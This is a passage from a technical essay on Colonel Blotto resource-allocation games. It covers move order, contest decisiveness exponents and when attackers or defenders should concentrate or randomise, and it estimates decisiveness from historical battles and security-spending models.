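If both sides value the fronts alike, it makes no difference who moves first. An attacker that sees 3 units on every front spreads its force evenly, as it would have done without looking, and so does a defender that sees 1 unit on every front. The side that moves first also can't gain by committing to an uneven split. If the defender commits to one, for example, the attacker can send a third as much to each front and have a 25% chance of winning each one.

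Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for fixed plans. The order of moves does not matter if the ratio of the leader's value to the follower's is the same on every front. If the ratio varies, the order can be irrelevant only if the ratio takes just two values across the fronts and the two budgets are in one particular proportion.

In all other cases the leader gains by moving first. In a two-front example from Liu and colleagues, the leader values the first front at 1 and the second at 5, while the follower values them at 1 and 0.5. The follower has a budget of 1.

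| Leader's budget | Order of moves | Leader's units on each front | Follower's units on each front | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Simultaneous | 0.025, 0.475 | 0.340, 0.660 | 2.161 | 1.223 |
| 0.5 | Leader first | 0.136, 0.364 | 0.559, 0.441 | 2.458 | 1.079 |
| 2 | Simultaneous | 0.667, 1.333 | 0.833, 0.167 | 4.889 | 0.611 |
| 2 | Leader first | 0.543, 1.457 | 0.847, 0.153 | 4.915 | 0.657 |

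With the smaller budget, the leader uses the first front as a diversion, putting more there than it otherwise would so that the follower moves units away from the front the leader wants. The leader gains 14% and the follower loses 12%. With the larger budget, the leader gives up some of the first front to concentrate on the second. Both sides gain, which is possible because the game is no longer constant-sum when the sides want different things.

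How much a leader can gain by moving first is limited by its share of the total budget. In a simultaneous game, a side can always secure that same share of the total value it places on the fronts by copying its opponent's plan, scaled to its own budget. A defender with three times the attacker's budget can therefore already secure at least 75% of the total value, so moving first can increase its payoff by no more than a third. An attacker with a quarter of the total resources could at most quadruple its payoff. Liu and colleagues find that the factor by which moving first raises the payoff can grow without limit as the leader's budget shrinks.

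### When unspent resources keep their value

In Friedman's theorem, unused units are worthless. Kovenock and Roberson also solve the game for sides that can keep what they don't spend, with each saved unit worth 1. Each side still divides its spending in proportion to the fronts' values, but it might leave part of its budget unspent.

With total value $V$ measured in the same units as the budgets, the weaker attacker spends $a$, which is its full budget or $V/4$, whichever is less. The defender spends its full budget or

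$$\sqrt{aV} - a,$$

whichever is less. Beyond that point, another unit would save the defender less than one unit's worth of fronts.

In the running example, the defender's last unit saves 1/16 of a front. The defender therefore spends all 90 units only if a front is worth at least 16 units to it. For less valuable fronts, it saves part of its budget and accepts greater losses:

| Value of each front, in units | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Fronts lost, out of 30 |
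|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 30 | 90 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

When each front is worth 4 units or less, the defender's larger budget gives it no advantage on the fronts. The defender spends the same amount as the attacker, loses half of the fronts and keeps the rest of its units for other uses. The larger-force rule has a similar threshold, since under that rule the defender commits all 90 units only if a front is worth at least 18.

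## Finding how decisive spending must be before concentration pays

In the running example, an attacker who knows the defence is spread evenly does best to concentrate on nine fronts when the larger force wins, and to spread over all thirty when the odds follow spending. Both winning rules are cases of one formula with an adjustable exponent. As the exponent rises, the attacker should at some point stop spreading, and at a higher value the defender should start to randomise.

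### The decisiveness exponent

With $x$ units from the attacker and $y$ from the defender, the attacker's chance of winning a front is

$$p(x,y) = \frac{x^r}{x^r+y^r}, \qquad r>0.$$

The exponent $r$ is the decisiveness of the front. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls it the "mass effect parameter". Its effect is easiest to see in the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^r.$$

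One unit against three has odds of 1 to 3 at $r=1$ (the proportional-odds rule) and 1 to 9 at $r=2$. As $r$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the larger-force rule.

| Decisiveness (r) | Attacker's chance with 1 unit against 3 | Attacker's chance with 3.3 units against 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.6% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 25% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 72.2% |
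| 50 | practically 0% | 99.2% |

*Contest Success Functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the formula from a few axioms, and *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) reviews the argument. The main axiom is independence, which means that in a contest with several sides, the outcome between any two depends only on what those two spend. Under a second axiom, symmetry, two sides that swap their amounts also swap their chances. These axioms lead to rules of the form $f(x)/(f(x)+f(y))$, where $f$ is an increasing function. The last axiom, that multiplying both amounts by the same factor leaves the chances unchanged, makes $f$ a power of spending, $x^r$.

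The axioms do not determine $r$, so it has to come from evidence about the front. Jia and colleagues describe a second derivation that helps interpret it. Suppose each side's performance is its spending multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. For one family of random factors, the formula above gives the exact chance of winning. A low $r$ then means that luck varies widely and often outweighs spending.

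### Up to r = 1, both sides spread evenly

Robson solves the game for any $r$ up to 1. Returns diminish throughout this range, as they do under proportional odds, so on equal fronts both sides still spread evenly. The attacker's chance on every front, and therefore the loss share, is

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho^{\,r}}.$$

With $\rho=3$, the defender loses an average of 7.5 fronts at $r=1$ and 11 at $r=0.5$. As $r$ approaches zero, spending matters less and the average loss approaches 15 fronts. Raising $r$ on any front helps the richer side. If the budgets are equal, raising $r$ doesn't change either side's expected winnings.

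Some fronts may be more decisive than others. Writing $r_j$ for the decisiveness of front $j$, Robson finds that each side divides its budget in proportion to

$$v_j\,\frac{r_j\,\rho^{\,r_j}}{(1+\rho^{\,r_j})^2}.$$

Suppose $r$ is 1 on half of the thirty fronts and 0.5 on the other half. The attacker sends 1.24 units to each of the more decisive fronts and 0.76 to each of the others, and the defender sends 3.71 and 2.29. The defender loses 9.24 fronts on average. But the two sides don't always spend more on the more decisive fronts. With a defender advantage of 9, both spend about 12% less on a front with $r=1$ than on one with $r=0.7$, because the front with $r=1$ is so one-sided that extra units change little.

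Xu and Zhou (2018), in *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game*, prove that a fixed-plan equilibrium always exists if $r$ is at most 1 on every front, whatever the budgets and values. They also construct examples in which none exists when $r$ exceeds 1 on a single front. Li and Zheng (2022), in *Pure strategy Nash Equilibrium in 2-contestant generalized lottery Colonel Blotto games*, study the existence and uniqueness of such equilibria in a more general version of the game. An $r$ above 1 does not always rule out a fixed-plan equilibrium, since one still exists on thirty equal fronts when $r$ is somewhat above 1.

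The limit also depends on what the sides want. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) considers prizes that depend on the number of fronts won, as in a majority contest, when each side pays for what it spends. With $n$ fronts, a fixed-plan equilibrium is guaranteed only for $r$ up to $2/(n+1)$, or 1/16 with 31 fronts. The difficulty is in choosing how much to spend in total. For $r$ up to 1, a player whose opponent spreads its spending evenly still does best to do the same. A side with a fixed budget and no other use for it doesn't have to choose a total.

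### Where concentration begins

Hirshleifer shows that when $r$ exceeds 1, each unit added to a front raises the chance of winning by more than the last until that chance reaches $(r-1)/2r$, and by less after that. At $r=2$ the turning point is a 25% chance, which takes 1.73 units against 3. A very small attack therefore adds little chance of winning per unit, as the last column shows.

| Attacker's units, against 3, at r = 2 | Chance of winning | Fronts won per unit |
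|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.054 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 30.8% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.167 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.160 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.133 |
| 10 | 91.7% | 0.092 |

The attacker gets the best value by sending 3 units to a front. It has enough units to do this on ten fronts, so it should attack ten and ignore the other twenty.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any budgets. The steps from here to the end of this subsection, and the defender's reply in the next, are an original derivation from the formula, not a published theorem. Let $d=D/n$ be the amount that an even defence puts on each front. An attack with $x$ units wins, per unit spent,

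$$\frac{p(x,d)}{x} = \frac{x^{r-1}}{x^r+d^{\,r}}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the amount that buys the most per unit:

$$x^* = d\,(r-1)^{1/r}, \qquad \text{which wins with probability } \frac{r-1}{r}.$$

If the attacker's average of $A/n$ units per front is at least $x^*$, it has reached the range of diminishing returns everywhere and should spread evenly. If its average is less than $x^*$, it should put $x^*$ on as many fronts as it can and leave the rest alone. Since $A/n = d/\rho$, concentration pays when $(r-1)^{1/r} > 1/\rho$, or equivalently

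$$r-1 > \rho^{-r}.$$

| Defender advantage (ρ) | Decisiveness above which the attacker concentrates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 9 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 1.03 |

The threshold falls as the defender gets stronger, because when an attacker is heavily outnumbered on every front, small attacks win little for the force they use. A very strong defender should therefore expect concentrated attacks even when the winning rule on each front differs only slightly from proportional odds.

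Above the threshold, the attacker's best number of fronts is

$$k^* = \frac{n}{\rho\,(r-1)^{1/r}},$$

and the loss share is $k^*/n$ multiplied by the chance of winning each one:

$$\frac{(r-1)^{(r-1)/r}}{r\,\rho}.$$

No other division of the attacker's units can exceed this figure, since no unit can yield more than the best return. The attacker may fall slightly short of this maximum when $k^*$ is not a whole number. In the running example at $r=1.5$, $k^*$ is 15.9. Attacking 16 fronts wins 5.29, which matches the maximum to two decimal places.

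The threshold stays the same if the fronts differ in value and the defender divides its units in proportion to value. The attacker then chooses fronts by their combined value instead of their number. It may not find a set that fits its budget exactly, particularly if a few fronts hold most of the value.

Just above the threshold, the attacker gains little by concentrating. At $r=1.3$ its best plan is to attack about 25 fronts, which wins 5.83, compared with 5.80 if it attacks all thirty. At $r=1.5$ the figures are 5.29 and 4.84. The difference is much larger at $r=2$:

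| Fronts attacked, r = 2 | Units on each | Chance on each | Expected fronts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 6 | 80% | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3 | 50% | 5.00 |
| 15 | 2 | 31% | 4.62 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 20% | 4.00 |
| 30 | 1 | 10% | 3.00 |

An attacker that attacks ten fronts wins 5, the same as it can expect in equilibrium under the larger-force rule. Concentrating too much also hurts the attacker, which does no better attacking five fronts than twenty.

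### The even defence lasts until r = 2

These figures assume that the defender spreads evenly. Whether it should depends on how it would reply to a concentrated attack.

As under the larger-force rule, the attacker must choose its ten fronts at random. A defender that knew them could put almost 9 units on each, with token amounts elsewhere, and lose only about one front at $r=2$. When the choice is random, every front is equally likely to be attacked, and the defender must decide whether to spread out its units or concentrate them.

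The defender's returns have the same shape as the attacker's. Against an attack of $x^*$ units, the defender gets the most protection per unit by putting $x^*(r-1)^{1/r}$ on a front. If it has at least this much for every front, it should spread evenly. Substituting for $x^*$ turns the condition into

$$d \;\ge\; d\,(r-1)^{2/r},$$

which holds whenever $r$ is no more than 2. The defender advantage cancels out, so the limit is the same for every defender at least as strong as the attacker.

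At $r=2$, for example, an even defence loses half of the ten attacked fronts. A defender that put 2 units on half of the fronts and 4 on the other half would lose 5.26 fronts on average against the same random attack. An attacker that learned the uneven amounts could win even more.

Between the threshold and $r=2$, the even defence and the random concentrated attack form an equilibrium, apart from a small rounding error when $k^*$ is not a whole number. The defender can publish its plan, as it can under proportional odds, but the attacker must keep its choice of fronts secret. The attacker also leaves many fronts alone, as it does under the larger-force rule.

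When $r$ is above 2, the even defence is no longer a best reply. At $r=3$ the attacker would send 3.75 units to each of eight random fronts and win 5.29 of them on average. The defender could reduce this to 4.61 by putting 4.74 units on each of 19 fronts and almost nothing on the other 11. But if it did so regularly, the attacker would look for the 11 weak fronts, so the defender must randomise too.

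| Decisiveness (r) | Best attack on a known even defence | Fronts lost, even defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All 30 fronts | 10.98 |
| 1 | All 30 | 7.50 |
| 1.25 | All 30 | 6.06 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 5.29 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.29 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.03 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.22 |

More decisive spending helps the larger side at first, but only up to $r=2$ if that side spreads its defence evenly and publicly. Above $r=2$, the attacker gains more and more from slightly outspending the defender on a few fronts.

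### Above r = 2, the single-contest results take over

A randomised defence can stop the loss from rising again. This relies on a result from research on contests for a single prize, where each side can spend as much as it likes but pays for every unit.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, study two bidders who compete for a prize worth $Q$ to each of them. For $r$ up to 2, each bids $Qr/4$. At $r=2$ each bids half the value of the prize and has an even chance of winning it, so expected profit is zero. For higher $r$ the formula would produce a loss, and a bidder would do better to bid nothing. Earlier writers had puzzled over this apparent overspending, but Baye and colleagues prove that no equilibrium involves it. For every $r$ above 2 there is an equilibrium in which both bidders randomise. If they can bid any amount, their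 combined spending averages the value of the prize, as it does in the all-pay auction.

Suppose bids must be whole numbers, the prize is worth 3 units and $r=3$. In equilibrium, each side bids nothing with probability 1/7, 1 unit with probability 3/7 and 2 units with probability 3/7. Each side expects a profit of 3/14 of a unit, which disappears as the gaps between allowed bids shrink.

Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, let the bidders value the prize differently and still find an equilibrium with the same payoffs as the all-pay auction. Average spending and the chances of winning also match, but the individual amounts do not. In an all-pay auction, a bidder may choose any amount in a continuous range. According to Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, for any finite $r$ above 2 the bidders in a symmetric equilibrium use only an infinite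 set of separate amounts that get closer together towards zero. Bids between these amounts do worse, which he describes as a cost of being "halfhearted".

The argument below extends these results to many fronts. It is again an original derivation, because no published proof appears to cover a fixed $r$ above 2 on many fronts with limited budgets. It uses General Lotto budgets, which limit spending only on average.

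Let $M$ be the distribution of bids in Baye and colleagues' equilibrium for a prize worth 6 units. The average bid is 3. No bid can earn a profit on average against $M$, so a bid of $x$ units wins with probability at most $x/6$. If the defender in the running example draws its amount on every front from $M$, the attacker can win at most $30/6=5$ fronts on average with its 30 units, however it divides them.

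The attacker can guarantee the same number. It leaves each front alone with probability two thirds and otherwise draws from $M$, which costs an average of 1 unit per front. A defender that puts $y$ units on a front holds it with probability at most

$$\frac23+\frac13\cdot\frac{y}{6}.$$

Over thirty fronts and 90 units, this adds up to 25, so the defender loses exactly 5 fronts for every $r$ of 2 or more. For general budgets, the loss share is $1/(2\rho)$ whenever the defender is at least as strong as the attacker.

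The proof has the same two steps as the one for the larger-force rule, with $M$ in place of the even draw between 0 and 6. At $r=2$ the defender can replace $M$ with a fixed 3 units, because

$$\frac{x^2}{x^2+9} \;\le\; \frac{x}{6} \quad\text{is the same as}\quad (x-3)^2 \ge 0.$$

### Strict budgets above r = 2

With a strict budget, the pairing of fronts that works under the larger-force rule may fail, because we have no reason to expect it to reproduce the separate amounts that Ewerhart describes. In *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019) treat the exact equilibrium under general winning rules as an open question. Their randomised plans stay within budget and come close to equilibrium when there are many fronts and the winning rule is close to the larger-force rule. This leaves a gap in the results for moderate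 values such as $r=3$.

Plans already described are enough to limit the error in the running example. Suppose the defender uses its paired draws between 0 and 6. Averaging the attacker's chance over those draws shows that $x$ units win a front with probability less than

$$\frac{x}{6}\cdot\frac{\pi/r}{\sin(\pi/r)}.$$

The second factor accounts for the defender using a plan designed for the larger-force rule. It is 1.07 at $r=5$ and 1.02 at $r=10$, so the attacker can win at most 5.34 and 5.08 fronts respectively. The attacker can guarantee a matching lower bound by using its own paired draws on ten random fronts. At $r=3$, simpler plans do better. The defender spreads its forces evenly, and the attacker sends 3⅓ units to each of nine random fronts.

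| Decisiveness (r) | Attacker can guarantee at least | Defender can limit the loss to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 4.71 | 5.29 |
| 5 | 4.66 | 5.34 |
| 10 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| 20 | 4.98 | 5.02 |

The equilibrium loss with strict budgets lies between the two columns, so an estimate of 5 fronts is off by at most about a third of a front at the values in the table. Between $r=3$ and $r=5$ the range is slightly wider, but these plans keep the loss between 4.4 and 5.7.

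A 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt, reanalysed by Baye and colleagues, provides a little evidence on contests in this range. Pairs of participants competed for a prize worth $8, and at $r=3$ they spent $3.34 each on average. Millner and Pratt compared this with a prediction of $6, from the formula that fails above $r=2$. The correct prediction is about $3.90. Participants spent significantly less than that too, and they could add to their bids over a short period instead of committing once. The results support the randomised solution over the old formula, but the experiment had only one prize and no budget to divide among fronts.

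### When the difference in spending matters

Every result so far depends on the ratio of the two sides' spending. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the difference between the two amounts determines the chance of winning:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\kappa(y-x)}}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how strongly a given difference affects the outcome. Skaperdas also derives this form by replacing the axiom about multiplication with one about addition. Under the new axiom, if both sides add the same amount to a front, their chances stay the same, so 3 units against 1 gives the same chances as 103 against 101.

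Hirshleifer gives two reasons for considering it. First, a side that spends nothing keeps some chance of winning, whereas under the ratio form it is certain to lose to any opposing force. Second, the returns to extra spending rise until the two sides are equal, which he considers more consistent with military experience than the ratio form, where returns always start to fall before that point.

The second property changes the result on concentration. A weaker attacker has fewer units per front, on average, than an evenly spread defender, so it is always in the range of increasing returns and always gains something by concentrating against an even defence. No threshold protects the defender. The size of the gain depends on the absolute budgets, as the next table shows for a defender advantage of 3 and an even defence, using Hirshleifer's formula with $\kappa=1$.

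| Attacker's and defender's units | Fronts won by spreading over all 30 | Fronts won by concentrating | Fronts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 13.50 | 13.51 | 7 |
| 30 and 90 | 3.58 | 6.57 | 7 |
| 300 and 900 | Almost 0 | 8.69 | 9 |

Multiplying both budgets by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\kappa$ by ten. With small budgets, every front is close to a coin toss and the attacker's plan hardly matters. With large budgets, the same budget ratio produces large differences on each front, and the contest resembles the larger-force rule. The defender advantage alone therefore no longer determines the loss. If the attacker's budget grows and the defender keeps three times as much, the outcome on each front becomes more deterministic and the defender has more reason to hide its allocation.

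The difference form also lets a side abandon a contest without randomising. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two sides value a single prize at 400 and 100, every unit has a cost, and $\kappa$ is 0.04. The first side spends about 66 units and the second spends nothing, yet the second still wins 6.7% of the time. When both sides value the prize less, neither spends anything and each has an even chance. Neither outcome is possible under the ratio form.

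The formula is continuous, with no jump at ties or at zero. *A Partial Solution to Continuous Blotto* (2017) points out that, by a theorem of Glicksberg, a Blotto game with a continuous winning rule always has an equilibrium, though it may be randomised. Finding it exactly is difficult. If the rule is a polynomial, the sides need to randomise over only a small number of fixed plans, so one approach is to approximate the real rule with a polynomial. A closer approximation brings the answer nearer to the true equilibrium but makes the game harder to compute.

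## Judging which winning rule a real front follows

The exponent $r$ determines whether an attacker should concentrate and whether a defender has to hide how much it assigns to each front. A defender seldom knows $r$ for its own fronts and has to infer it from past results or, where there are none, from what it knows about how the contest works.

### Three questions about a front

One test of which rule a front follows is whether the same side wins when both sides spend the same amounts again. Under the larger-force rule, it always does. Under the proportional-odds rule, two contests with 3 units against 1 have the same winner only 62.5% of the time. That share rises to 82% at $r=2$ and 99% at $r=5$. The test requires unequal spending, because equal spending gives each side an even chance at any $r$. If the side that spends less keeps winning, it probably has an advantage that isn't counted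 in the spending figures.

The effect of a small lead helps indicate which rule a front follows. Near equal spending, each 1% of lead adds about $r/4$ percentage points to a side's chance of winning, so a 10% lead matters little at $r=1$ and a great deal at $r=10$.

The chance of winning a front may depend on the ratio of the two forces or on the difference between them. In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) questions whether 1,001 soldiers against 1,000 should have the same chance as two against one, as the difference form implies. That is hard to believe of two armies. Hirshleifer expects the ratio to matter on a uniform battlefield where both sides are fully informed and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He expects the difference to matter where the losing side can take refuge, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. If a side that commits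 nothing still keeps part of the prize, the ratio formula is wrong at least when one side's force is at or near zero.

### Reading decisiveness from past results

Taking logarithms of the odds formula from the previous section gives a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + r\,\ln\frac{x}{y}.$$

The slope is $r$. The constant $a$ allows for an advantage that does not depend on numbers, such as better ground, and is zero if equal forces have equal chances.

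Suppose a side wins 50% of its contests at equal force, 80% when it has twice the opponent's force and 90% when it has three times as much. The log odds of winning are 0, 1.39 and 2.20, and the logs of the force ratios are 0, 0.69 and 1.10. Each log odds figure is twice the corresponding log ratio, so $r$ is 2.

When $a$ is zero, contests at two to one are enough to estimate $r$, which is then the base-2 logarithm of the odds. The last column below shows how uncertain the estimate remains after 100 such contests.

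| Wins with twice the force | Decisiveness (r) | Approximate 95% range from 100 contests |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| 67% | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2.2 to 4.1 |
| 97% | 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.7 |

High values of $r$ are hard to estimate because the estimate depends on a few upsets. If the larger side wins every contest, the best-fitting $r$ is infinite, but the record may still be consistent with a moderate value. For example, thirty wins out of thirty at two to one do not rule out an $r$ of 3.3. A given number of contests is most informative at the force ratio where the stronger side wins about 92% of the time. That ratio is about 11 to 1 if $r$ is 1, but only 1.6 to 1 if $r$ is 5.

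Real contests rarely fall into groups with the same force ratio, and the odds can't be observed from a single battle. Researchers therefore use logistic regression, which finds the values of $a$ and $r$ that make the recorded wins and losses most likely. If the contest divides a prize instead of producing a winner, the method is simpler because the two shares take the place of $p$ and $1-p$, and even one observation gives an estimate.

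### Estimates from battles

Hwang applied this method to two sets of battles. The first covers 315 battles from European wars of the seventeenth century and the years just after it. The largest group, 108 battles, comes from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. Force in this set is the number of soldiers on each side. The second set has 188 observations from the Second World War, taken from the military historian Trevor Dupuy. It gives only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", an estimate of fighting strength, rather than troop numbers. The regressions on both sets allow for differences between armies, and the first also allows for differences between wars.

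Each of the older battles has a winner and a loser, so it could be recorded as a win or a loss. Hwang tossed a coin for each battle to decide which side's point of view to use. As a check, he repeated the analysis with every battle entered from both sides and adjusted the standard error for the duplication.

| Battles | Observations | Estimated r | Standard error | Implied wins with twice the force |
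|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth-century wars, one side of each battle | 315 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Seventeenth-century wars, both sides | 630 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 64% |
| Second World War | 188 | 3.42 | 0.68 | 91% |

By these estimates, the older battles were slightly less decisive than proportional odds. The Second World War estimate lies in the range where a defender has to randomise, but it is less certain than the table suggests. The largest force ratio in that data set, 7.54, is the inverse of the smallest, 0.1326, and the median is exactly 1. This suggests that each engagement appears twice, once from each side, leaving only 94 independent results. In that case the standard error should be about 0.96 instead of 0.68, and the 95% range for $r$ would run from 1.5 to 5.3, which includes values below 2, where an even, public defence is still safe.

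Hwang also tested whether the ratio or the difference fits better, using a formula that includes both:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\dfrac{\kappa}{1-\theta}\left(x^{1-\theta}-y^{1-\theta}\right)\right]}.$$

At $\theta=0$ only the difference matters, and as $\theta$ approaches 1 the formula approaches the ratio form with $r=\kappa$. For every soldier the enemy adds, a side must add $(x/y)^\theta$ to keep its chances the same. An army of 2,000 facing 1,000 would need one more soldier for each one the enemy adds under the difference form, and two more under the ratio form.

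For the older battles, Hwang estimates $\theta$ at 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with the ratio form and far from the difference form. The estimate stays between 1.00 and 1.28 when he excludes very large armies, allows for garrisons, drops the adjustment for wars, or keeps only battles between eight major armies. He could not run the test on the Second World War data because they contain no absolute numbers.

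Evidence from other kinds of contest is less clear. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, report that a formula based on the difference in effort fit best in Jia's study of professional basketball. They also describe earlier research in which two formulas with different assumptions about chance were almost impossible to tell apart, with some data sets favouring one and some the other.

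A further estimate comes from battles fought between 1600 and 1973. *On the Production of Victory* (2002), by Rotte and Schmidt, estimates how much different factors raised the attacker's chance of success. Jia and Skaperdas reproduce the results:

| Factor | Change in the attacker's chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Force ratio, one unit higher | 5 |
| Leadership | 45 |
| Morale | 27 |
| Intelligence | 26 |
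| Logistics | 20 |
| Surprise | 14 |

The average attacker had 2.16 times the defender's force. If its chance of success was near one half, a gain of 5 percentage points per unit of force ratio implies an $r$ of about 0.45. This conversion is rough because the study did not use the power formula, but the result agrees with Hwang's finding that numbers alone had a modest effect in the older battles.

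The leadership and morale figures need more caution. Military historians scored these qualities knowing who had won, and may have credited the winners with better leaders. Jia and Skaperdas cite Reiter and Stam, who argue that this bias is not severe because few of the scores correlate strongly with victory.

Results for whole wars cannot replace results for single fronts. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (Henderson and Bayer, 2018) finds that states with greater military capabilities are more likely to win their wars, whether or not they are also richer or more democratic. But a war combines many battles, which averages out much of the luck. Suppose one side has 1.5 times the other's force in each of 31 independent battles, $r$ is 1, and whoever wins most of the battles wins the war. The stronger side wins 60% of the battles but about 87% of such wars. Estimating $r$ from the wars would therefore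 give 4.7 instead of 1.

### Why the slope can mislead

The older figure, 0.70, comes from counts of soldiers, while the newer one, 3.42, comes from a measure of fighting strength. Soldiers differ in training and equipment, and a regression on troop numbers alone treats the effects of these differences as luck. The gap between the two figures therefore need not mean that war became more decisive.

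This error can be large. Suppose the true $r$ is 3, but one side's soldiers are each worth two of the other's, and the records do not show which side has the better troops. A side with twice as many soldiers then wins 98% of the time if its soldiers are better and 50% if they are worse. If both cases are equally common, it wins 74% of the time overall, which implies an $r$ of only 1.5. If the better soldiers are each worth three of the others, the estimate falls to 0.66. Unrecorded differences in quality could therefore produce Hwang's older estimate even if the battles were highly decisive.

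A second error comes from commanders choosing their forces based on the odds they expect. A commander with poor troops may bring more of them. If the extra numbers always exactly made up for the lower quality, every battle would be even, and the regression would show no effect of numbers.

Forces also change during a contest. Jia and Skaperdas point out that a side sure of victory may hold back its reserves, while one that expects to lose may stop committing troops. They consider this a greater problem in small battles than in large ones. According to Jia and colleagues, the basketball study dealt with similar behaviour by excluding games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. It also excluded games after 31 March, when some teams already knew where they would finish.

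Jia and Skaperdas recommend using an instrumental variable where possible, meaning something that affects the size of a force but has no other connection to the result. Heavy rain might work if it delayed one side's reinforcements, but not if it also turned the battlefield to mud, since mud could directly affect who wins.

Battles that never took place cause a third error. A badly outnumbered side usually retreats or surrenders unless it has some hidden advantage, such as a strong position. The smaller force therefore had a good chance in an unusually high share of the lopsided battles on record. Suppose a force meets an opponent a third of its size 100 times. The opponent surrenders 60 times, fights 40 times and wins half of those fights. Based on the battles alone, the larger force succeeds 50% of the time and $r$ is zero. If surrenders count as wins, it succeeds 80% of the time and $r$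 is about 1.3. The estimate that includes surrenders is the relevant one for a defender that wants to know how many fronts it will keep.

All three errors usually make spending look less decisive than it is. An estimate from historical records is therefore usually a lower bound on how decisive spending is, unless the measure of force includes judgements made after the result was known. Repeated trials in which an experimenter sets both budgets avoid the second and third errors, and software defenders can often run them, although armies can't.

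### Security spending and the chance of a breach

Research on information security usually asks how a firm's own spending affects its chance of a breach. The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A system has a vulnerability $v$, which is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on protection. With extra spending $z$, the chance falls to $S$, for which Gordon and Loeb propose two families of functions:

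$$S_1 = \frac{v}{(1+\alpha z)^\beta}, \qquad S_2 = v^{\,1+\alpha z}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how productive the spending is. In both families, each extra unit of spending reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and no amount of spending reduces it to zero.

The first family includes the proportional-odds rule as seen by a defender whose opponent never changes its effort. If the attacker spends 1 unit and the defender already has 3, then $v$ is 25%. Setting $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=1$ gives

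$$S_1 = \frac{0.25}{1+0.25z} = \frac{1}{1+(3+z)},$$

which is the attacker's share of the spending. Four more units of defence halve the chance of a breach to 12.5%. For other values of $\beta$ the match with the power formula is only approximate, but on a well-defended front $\beta$ plays much the same role as $r$. Doubling a large defence divides the chance of a breach by about $2^\beta$ in one formula and $2^r$ in the other.

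In the second family, each unit of spending multiplies the chance of a breach by the same factor, as happens under the difference form when the defender is far ahead. With the same $v$ and $\alpha$, four more units cut the chance to 6.25%, and twelve more cut it to 0.4%, compared with 6.25% in the first family. Data on defences of very different sizes could therefore distinguish the two families, but data on defences of similar size would not.

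Gordon and Loeb chose these functions because they satisfy a few general assumptions, and did not fit them to breach data. Tanaka, Matsuura and Sudoh (2005), in *Vulnerability and information security investment*, used data from Japanese local governments to study how security spending varies with vulnerability. Their study tests the model's predictions about spending decisions, but doesn't measure how much the spending reduces breaches, which is needed to estimate $r$.

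A firm that tries to measure this itself will face the same errors as a historian of battles. Organisations that expect more attacks spend more, so high spending can go together with many breaches. Better monitoring also finds breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. The attacker's effort is usually unknown, and the Gordon-Loeb functions treat it as fixed, so they can't show how an attacker would respond if the firm strengthened one system and left another alone.

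The larger-force rule is no better as a default. Paarporn and Marden call it the canonical choice in work on allocation games, including those about computer networks, but this describes modellers' usual assumption. The three questions are a better guide to a particular system. Guessing a password of known length resembles the larger-force rule, because an attacker who can try every combination is certain to succeed. Whether deceptive emails to staff succeed depends much more on luck.

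### Three meanings of a smooth curve

Suppose the data show that an attacker with 1 unit against 3 wins a quarter of the time, as under the proportional-odds rule. This could mean three different things.

Luck may decide each front independently. Or the larger force may always win, but neither side knows how strong the attacker's units are. If they turn out to be stronger than expected, they are stronger on every front at once. Or the sides may divide each front's value, with a quarter going to the attacker.

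Jia and colleagues describe Skaperdas and Vaidya's model of a court, in which ignorance alone can make a litigant's chance of winning change smoothly with the evidence. A judge compares the evidence from the two parties, combines it with a prior belief about the case, and rules for the plaintiff if guilt seems more likely than not, with no randomness in the ruling. A litigant who knew the judge's prior belief would face a version of the larger-force rule and could work out exactly how much evidence was enough to win. If the litigants think every prior belief between 0 and 1 is equally likely, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the evidence, as under proportional odds.

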